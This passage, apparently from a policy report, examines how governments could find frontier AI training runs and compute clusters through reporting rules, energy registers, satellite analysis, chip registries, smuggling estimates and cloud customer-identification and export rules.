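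American officials would have to adjust outside estimates too. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main training total, while the state laws count both toward the threshold. An official who copied only the main column could leave out a developer that crossed the threshold during fine-tuning.

Documents can also show which products share a pre-training run. When AIAL checked OpenAI's training-data summaries, it couldn't tell whether a model called Luna was the base for another called Sol, which would affect whether Sol needed its own summary. AIAL decided to treat such models as separate in future, but the Commission could ask OpenAI whether Sol was built on Luna.

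A regulator that has both a model's design and the hardware records can check one against the other. Suppose the developer of the invented model near the threshold reported only 20 trillion tokens, half the real number. Its initial run would then appear to have used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of 10^26. But 30,000 chips running for 94 days would have needed a utilization of only 20% to do that much work, well below the usual range for a large run. The low figure might have an innocent explanation, such as long breakdowns, which should appear in the developer's logs.

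This check works only if the regulator can trust the reported chip-hours. A developer willing to understate its token count could also report a shorter training run than it carried out, or leave an unreleased model out of its answer. The regulator would then need figures from someone else, such as the cloud provider that billed for the chips or the company that runs the data center.

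## Finding the data centers

A company can misreport how long it trained a model, but 100,000 AI chips are harder to hide because they need a large building, a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. A regulator that knows where the big clusters are can question the people who own and run them, then compare their answers with the developer's. To find the clusters, it can make owners report them or look for the sites itself using other agencies' registers, satellite images and records of chip sales. The US government came close to requiring reports in 2024, but the rule never took effect.

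### The American reporting proposal

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to disclose their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand records from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense.

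On January 26, 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Paul Weiss calls this a pilot. It could not reveal a developer that officials had never heard of. A general duty to report would have followed under a proposed rule that September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). (The bureau is the part of the department that administers export controls.) Each quarter, an American company or resident would have had to email the bureau if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

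- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)

The 2023 order set the link-speed threshold at 100 Gbit/s and counted only machines in a single data center. The proposal raised the threshold and dropped the single-site condition, so it could also cover a cluster spread over several buildings.

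The bureau would reply to the email with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fill in anything missing and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. The questions had to cover training activities and how the company protected them, who owned and held the model's parameters, the results of adversarial safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. They did not have to cover a cluster's address or the chips inside it, but the bureau could have asked about both, because the list was a minimum, and the order required owners to report locations anyway.

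The Bureau of Industry and Security expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time for each of 15 companies. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential, so outsiders would not have seen the resulting list.

After its first report, a company would have had to file every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing to report. This rule is sensible because it helps officials tell whether a company has stopped training large models or has only stopped reporting.

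Under the quarterly schedule, a company could plan and finish a training run before its next notice was due. Suppose it decided on May 1 to start a run on May 10 and finished on June 8. Its April 15 notice would have been correct when sent, and the next would not have been due until July 15, five weeks after the run ended. The definition of who had to report covered only individuals in the United States and entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches. Read literally, it left out a foreign corporation that owned a cluster in Texas in its own name, although most foreign owners would probably use an American subsidiary.

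President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Biden administration had not published a final rule before leaving office, according to ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reports that Trump issued a new order three days later, directing his advisers to identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with the new policy. The proposed rule has no legal force, though the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it. A later administration could revive it without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Defense Production Act in force.

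### What the cluster threshold would have caught

The proposal doesn't specify a number format for its threshold of 10^20. The threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit reading seems better now, because the text refers to a theoretical maximum for AI training and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers.

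A data center can reach the threshold with fewer chips if they are newer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each, so some 20,000 of them would be enough.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilization.

| H100s | Number format | Peak operations per second | Above the cluster threshold? | Days to 10^26 operations |
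|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^19 | No | 146 |
| 25,000 | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^19 | No | 117 |
| 25,000 | 8-bit | 4.9 × 10^19 | No | 58 |
| 51,000 | 8-bit | 1.0 × 10^20 | Yes | 29 |
| 102,000 | 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^20 | Yes | 29 |

The two thresholds in the proposal therefore don't match. A cluster just above the reporting threshold could train a frontier model in a month. A cluster of 25,000 H100s, well below that threshold, could train one in about four months at 16-bit precision, and its owner would not have to report the hardware.

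The developer would still have had to report the run. But the main reason to collect reports on clusters is to check what developers declare, and the proposal offered no such check on a developer that rented 25,000 chips and didn't report the run. To catch every cluster that could reach 10^26 operations within six months, the threshold would have to be about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is a sixth of the proposed figure and equivalent to only about 8,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. The bureau would then have received many more reports, most of them probably about clusters that serve customers or train smaller models, so a lower threshold would make sense only if the reporting form were very short.

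H100 servers commonly have 400 Gbit/s connections for each chip, which makes the network condition less of a problem. But an owner could join two halves of a cluster with slower links and argue that each half was a separate cluster below the threshold. The bureau would have needed the network plans to settle this.

### Registers made for other purposes

Energy officials measure data centers in megawatts, so an AI regulator using their records would have to convert megawatts to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 supports 1.1 million H100-equivalents (a measure of computing power that applies to any chip) with 946 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads. That is about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At this rate, a cluster at the 8-bit threshold would need roughly 43 megawatts. Older chips would deliver less computing power for the same electricity.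 The table applies the same rate to two European reporting rules.

| Rule | Smallest site covered | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy register | 500 kilowatts | 600 |
| UK bill, data centers serving other companies | 1 megawatt | 1,200 |
| UK bill, data centers a company runs for itself | 10 megawatts | 12,000 |
| US proposal of 2024, for comparison | 10^20 operations per second, about 43 megawatts | 50,000 |

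The European registers should therefore include any single site large enough to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, along with many sites that have nothing to do with AI.

Data center operators in the EU must report each center's floor area and installed power, along with contact details for the center, its operator and its owner, according to Inside Energy and Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). The first reports were due by September 15, 2024. None of these items shows whether the servers contain AI chips. But officials could start with the centers that have the most installed power per unit of floor area, because modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, as Cottier and Bye point out.

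The reported figures can be far below a growing site's current power. European Commission rules require operators to report a weighted average if a site's installed IT power changes during the reporting period. An operator that had 20 megawatts until the end of September and 120 megawatts for the rest of the year would report 45 megawatts. An AI regulator would want the year-end figure and would probably have to ask the operator for it.

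The AI Office and the energy database both belong to the Commission, so an AI official may need little more than a colleague's permission to consult the database, subject to the confidentiality rules. Outsiders see only the aggregated figures on the public dashboard, though their access may improve. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* reports that in July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft of a mandatory rating scheme with an electronic label for data centers. Public labels for individual sites would give researchers a list of buildings to examine.

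Some operators may not report. The technical study *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* compares the number of data centers that reported in each member state with an estimate of how many exist. An AI regulator should read that comparison before drawing any conclusion from a building's absence from the register.

The UK treats data centers as critical infrastructure. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators above the thresholds in the table to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them. It would know who runs each large data center and whom to contact there, but would have no particular reason to ask what the tenants are training.

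American records are more scattered but can reveal more about a single site. The Energy Information Administration's voluntary surveys measure electricity use, while a local permit file may contain the building plans. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records behind a public tracking site, including the Environmental Protection Agency's facility registry and California's air permits, backup generator registrations and environmental reviews. Texas publishes a list of data centers for tax purposes. *The Machine That Builds the Machine* cites that list's entry for Galaxy Helios II LLC, but an AI regulator could learn very little from the name. It also cites a Texas environmental filing titled "Poolside Initial Application", which names the AI developer Poolside, so officials who handle air pollution may learn a developer's name before AI officials do.

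### How researchers find and measure a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a news report, a company announcement, a social media post or someone else's database. It learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times* and knew only that some were in Madison County. Its researchers looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Companies tend to reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the next one easier to recognize. Researchers sometimes find other sites during a search, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, and also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

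From above, an AI data center can look a lot like a warehouse, but a combination of three features usually gives it away:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- **Backup generators:** a row of diesel units alongside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks
- **A substation:** in the US, usually a gray slab covered with boxes and cables; in China, often a building with cables coming out of it

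The cooling equipment also allows an estimate of the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating each unit's capacity to its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

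The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Suppose an image shows 40 units with an estimated capacity of 5 megawatts each, and the overhead is 1.1. The IT power is then about 182 megawatts. If the site uses current Nvidia chips that need about 2.1 kilowatts each, counting their share of the servers and network, it can power about 87,000 of them, or roughly 217,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than four times the 8-bit cluster threshold, so the site would exceed the threshold even if the estimate had a sizable error.

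Epoch AI's cooling model could in theory be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those same cases. From a broader analysis, Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

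Misidentifying the type of cooling can badly distort a power estimate. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausibly high for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. The model currently can't measure the standard data centers of Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI hardware, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

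Permits fill some of these gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit stating how many it will have and how powerful they are. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but it is a weaker guide at the largest AI data centers, where it is increasingly far below the peak. Applications may also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Unlike a satellite image, a permit can describe a building before anyone has cleared the land, but the company may later change its plans.

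Tax agreements, grid operators' announcements and companies' own reports can add more information. For the data center in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses and Oracle owns, Epoch AI found six sources on power capacity. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. A regulator with legal powers could ask the utility for the exact number, but this range is already narrow enough to decide which sites to visit.

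A regulator could also buy some of this work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data center model based partly on satellite images. Epoch AI publishes its method but, according to FAS, does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, so a government team would still need some training.

### How much of the world the datasets cover

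Epoch AI's data center database began with 13 sites in November 2025 and now covers 96, with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. The database's estimated coverage of the world's AI computing capacity has risen from 15% to 46% in about a year, but it could still be missing anywhere from a fifth to more than two thirds of that capacity. Epoch AI lists these as the five largest sites by computing power.

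| Data center | Hardware owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 8-bit cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 22 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 20 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 16 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 15 |
| Google Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 | 13 |

The figure for Colossus 2 is well below the 1.5 million on Epoch AI's trends page. The two pages may use different dates or count planned capacity differently. Both figures are far above any likely threshold, so the difference doesn't affect whether the site would be covered.

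Epoch AI warns that its database may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold significant computing power. But a cluster at the 8-bit threshold needs only about 43 megawatts, and one that could train a frontier model in six months needs about seven. The database is therefore a good list of the world's largest AI data centers, but much weaker as a list of all the places where someone could train a frontier model.

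An older Epoch AI dataset lists computing clusters, including many that are too small for the data center database. To build it, researchers ran web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to extract cluster names from the results, and then looked up each cluster by hand. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* estimates that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's cluster computing power in early 2025, and 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s. This method finds clusters that someone has written about, so it will tend to miss those whose owners avoid publicity.

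The cluster dataset is even less useful for finding data centers in China, because its Chinese entries are anonymous and have rounded specifications, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*.

SemiAnalysis has mapped more buildings, though it counts data centers of every kind. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that it tracks more than 5,000 facilities outside China and more than 1,000 inside, and that it estimates China's total capacity at over 24 gigawatts. They found that published estimates of that capacity differed by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant in China does not file an American annual report, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the original documents are in Chinese. An American regulator without Chinese-speaking staff would have little chance of resolving such differences.

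### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Cottier and Bye's November 2026 study for Epoch AI shows how much can be learned from outside about a data center in a country where the regulator has no powers. It covers one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Elsewhere, the researchers found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that they could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

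Epoch AI then had to work out whether the buildings were running. One satellite image showed what looked like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also treats the cars parked outside one building as evidence. Three buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. According to a local government notice, completion papers for the fourth were filed around September 23, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to fit it out.

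Satellite images don't show the chips, so the researchers inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs were in operation. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and they put the whole site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate implies that Horinger had used 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible for one of the company's largest sites.

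The central estimate is 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, above the threshold in the American proposal, but the low end of the range is below it. Even the central estimate doesn't settle whether Horinger has a reportable cluster. Epoch AI's timeline implies that the three operating buildings have about 19,000, 22,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, so none of them would pass on its own. The two larger ones are in the same zone and would pass together if a fast enough network connects them. No satellite image will show that, and only Huawei or its contractors could answer the question. (The proposal would not have covered Huawei in any case.)

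If the whole campus could train one model at 40% utilization, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 18 days. Export controls have left Huawei's chips much less efficient than Nvidia's, but this site could still train a model that would count as a frontier model under American law.

Horinger is also a fairly easy case, because Huawei makes and owns the chips. Another site in Inner Mongolia, run by the data center company VNET, is probably larger, at 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips there. A regulator would know the building's location and approximate size, but not which company to contact.

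### Following the chips

A regulator can also start from the chips, since Nvidia and a few other companies sell most of them. Sales records give good totals but reveal little about where the chips are. A buyer could assemble 51,000 H100s through 17 unremarkable orders of 3,000, placed by three subsidiaries. The totals can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to its estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips, which had failed to subtract Oracle's from the "Other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total and enough for about 20 clusters at the 8-bit threshold.

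A chip registry would record where each chip goes after the first sale. *OHGOOD* proposes that a nonprofit give every powerful AI chip an identifier and record its creation, each change of owner, any rental and its destruction. An official could then add up the chips at one address, whoever had bought them. This would work only if owners reported resales honestly and someone visited the sites periodically to count the chips. The registry would also need a rule for chips that an owner moves between buildings, because a change of location matters more to an AI regulator than a change of ownership.

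No such registry exists, but Congress may soon require part of one. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to use some method of checking whether the chips had ended up in a forbidden location. The Commerce Department would choose from options that include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

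Location signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The method can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it can't identify the building.

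The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that if owners can predict the date, they can move the evidence beforehand. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

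The Chip Security Act's prospects improved in early December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that three of them will join the annual defense bill. The Act is probably one of the three. Even if it passes, its tracking requirement will apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, so the law would leave most of the world's AI chips untracked.

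In March 2026, the administration also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The Commerce Department could have used the license applications to learn the intended destination of every large shipment abroad.

### Chips that go missing

A buyer determined to hide a cluster could use chips whose recorded location is false. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, the smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and be enough for 13 clusters at the 8-bit threshold.

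Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It started with alleged cases of diversion totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 and the resale method 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases.

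Most of the uncertainty is about the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. Estimates from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The table gives medians and 90% ranges in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI reports them.

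| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. CNAS (2025) describes its median estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024 as an extrapolation from known cases. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a better estimate.

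Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a sixfold difference is large enough to need explaining.

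For a regulator looking for clusters, the size of each diversion matters as much as the total. Some Chinese sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, far too few for a frontier training run. But two alleged cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's diversion list. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Neither allegation had been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate, and the gap of about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed may have an innocent explanation. A registry would make such comparisons between import records and physical counts routine.

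Smuggled chips can also distort estimates made from satellite images. At Horinger, the researchers assumed that Huawei had filled its buildings with its own chips, which need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts. If a Chinese operator filled a similar site with smuggled latest-generation Nvidia chips, the cooling equipment would look the same, but the site's 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

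## Learning who rents the computing power

A regulator with a complete map of data centers would know the buildings and probably their owners, but not necessarily the companies training models inside. Several contracts can separate a building's owner from the developer using it. For example, a property company might lease a hall to an operator, a cloud provider might fill it with chips, and a reseller might rent a block of those chips. The reseller's customer may be a subsidiary that a developer set up only to rent them. None of these companies has to know the whole chain, only the customer it bills.

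Suppose a developer based in Beijing has a Singaporean subsidiary that rents 8,000 H100s for six months from a local reseller. The reseller rents them from an American cloud provider with a data center in Malaysia. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, the chips could perform about 10^26 operations in that time. Satellite images would show the building, and local records might name the provider. The provider's invoices name the reseller. Only the reseller has a contract with the subsidiary, and it may never have heard of the parent company in Beijing.

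Customer identification, or know-your-customer (KYC), would require each company in the chain to identify its customers and their owners. Banks already do this to detect money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the equivalent for computing power as checking the customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. The US government proposed such checks for cloud providers in 2024, and since November 2026 it has required a narrower version for some data centers abroad.

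### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, published on January 29, 2024, applied to American companies offering infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power on which customers run their own software. It rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's order of October 2023, which also led to the proposal for reporting clusters, added a concern about foreign customers that train large AI models.

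The identity checks came mainly from the 2021 order and covered every foreign account, however small. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program with these steps:

1. Find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them are American, the rules don't apply to the account.
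2. Collect a foreign customer's name, address, country of incorporation, owners, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and the places from which it will use the service.
3. Verify the identity before opening the account, using documents or other evidence, and follow a set procedure if this fails.
4. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
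5. Certify the program to the Commerce Department every year.

The yearly certificate to the department would have had to include the number of customers, the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider hadn't verified, and the names of all foreign resellers. The customers' names would have stayed with the provider until investigators asked for them.

An American provider also had to make sure its foreign resellers ran equivalent programs. If it knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. In the example, the Singaporean reseller would have had to identify the subsidiary before giving it access to any chips. The department might have little direct power over a reseller in Singapore, but it could hold the reseller's American supplier responsible.

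The ownership test was less suited to finding developers because it was used to identify individuals. If the Beijing company has thousands of shareholders, perhaps none holds 25%, and the reseller would have had to decide which person had substantial control. A regulator listing developers mainly needs the parent company's name, which providers did not have to collect.

### Reports on foreign training runs

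The second part of the proposal would have required providers to report to the department any transaction with a foreign person, or on a foreign person's behalf, that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Reports would have been due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. Each report had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, describe how the customer protected the trained model, and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of AI chip. It didn't have to include the data center's address, although the provider would know it and the department could ask follow-up questions.

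Signing a contract for such a run counted as a transaction, so the report could arrive before training began. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave other examples, including an investor that pays a foreign company in cloud credits and a training run that grows larger than planned. If the provider's machines were in someone else's building, the provider, not the landlord, had to report.

A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to the American provider, which had to file with the department within 30 days of the transaction. The department would therefore learn of the imaginary developer's six-month run while it was still under way, but a customer with 51,000 H100s could finish a run of the same size in 29 days, before the department heard of it.

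The proposal set no compute threshold. The department was to define the technical conditions in later rules, so providers could not yet tell which contracts they would have to report.

Providers also needed to know how much they were expected to find out. The duty applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, a term the proposal took from US export regulations. Under those regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. A provider that rented 8,000 closely networked chips to an unknown company for six months could not safely avoid asking what the chips were for. But a provider that asked, received a plausible lie and saw nothing to contradict it would probably have lacked the knowledge that triggered the duty. The yearly certificate had to describe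 the provider's tools for detecting large training runs, so the department could at least have seen which providers had none.

Neither part of the proposal covered American customers unless they had a foreign beneficial owner. Cloud providers would therefore have reported nothing about most of the leading developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The companion proposal of September 2024 would have required those developers to report their training runs, but the government could not have checked their reports against any from cloud providers.

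The cloud proposal has never had legal force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the 2023 order. The department doesn't appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. The revocation left Trump's 2021 order in place, so the department could probably revive the identity checks more easily than the training reports.

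### A Senate bill that added chip sellers

In December 2024, Republican Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have issued customer identification standards for cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips within a year. At a minimum, these companies would have had to record a foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, and where the customer would use the product, and to report customers or transactions that could pose national security risks. The maximum fine would have been $1 million a day.

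Including chip sellers would have helped a regulator identify foreign developers that buy their own hardware instead of using a cloud provider. Records of where the chips were used would also have let the regulator count the chips at each address, as a chip registry would. But sellers only had to check foreign buyers, so the standards would not have covered sales to American owners such as Meta.

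The bill would have sent nearly all of this information to one office, which would also have received the addresses of large clusters from their owners and safety reports from developers. Officials there could have checked what a developer reported about itself against what its suppliers reported. The administration's separate proposals would have allowed this comparison only for foreign customers. The bill expired when that Congress ended, two weeks after its introduction.

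### The export rule now in force

Before November 2026, renting computing power to a Chinese company was mostly outside US export controls, so a company that could not legally import an H100 could use one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its regulations and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

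The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

The rule regulates rentals of computing power by requiring licenses for the chips. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same requirement applies when a data center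 that already has the chips starts providing that much computing power to covered companies, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. Centers that were already serving these companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold is low compared with those for frontier models. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 758 H100s. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, these chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. At 8-bit precision, they would take half as long.

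The imaginary developer's 8,000 H100s are more than ten times the threshold. To stay below it, the developer would have to spread them over at least 11 data centers. Even that might not work, because the threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Eleven sites training one model together might well fit this description. But if 11 different companies owned them, each operator would see only its own few hundred chips and might not know about the others.

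To apply the rule, an operator must now find out several things:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer
- how much computing power the customers from those countries can use, including at linked sites
- whether they use it for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which are exempt

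Asking about the ultimate parent improves on the 2024 proposal because it provides the name needed for a list of developers. The exemption is harder to apply because the operator would have to notice when a customer's use of the chips changes. For example, a social media company could rent 5,000 chips for its recommendation system and later use them to train a language model.

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). So the imaginary American provider could bring its chips into Malaysia without that license, but the exemption would not let it serve the Beijing company. The monthly reports could also help officials map American-owned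 chips in the five countries.

Some operators may already be collecting this information for commercial reasons. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners face a 51% quota for customers from outside China, which they can't meet without knowing their customers' nationality. The quota is much looser than the new rule, though. If it applies to computing power, a site with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the licensing threshold.

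The rule will give the government some information about who rents chips, but it does not create a register of developers. The bureau decides on license applications case by case and should learn something about the customers from each one. An operator that turns away Chinese customers has no reason to apply, so the bureau learns nothing about its remaining customers. A French or Emirati developer could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway without triggering the license requirement. The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the United States, since it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. Because the threshold counts computing power for any purpose except recommendations, many customers above it will be running models rather than training them.

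| | 2024 cloud proposal | S. 5616 | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the customer | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Cloud providers and chip sellers | Chip exporters and data center operators |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | All foreign customers | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other listed countries |
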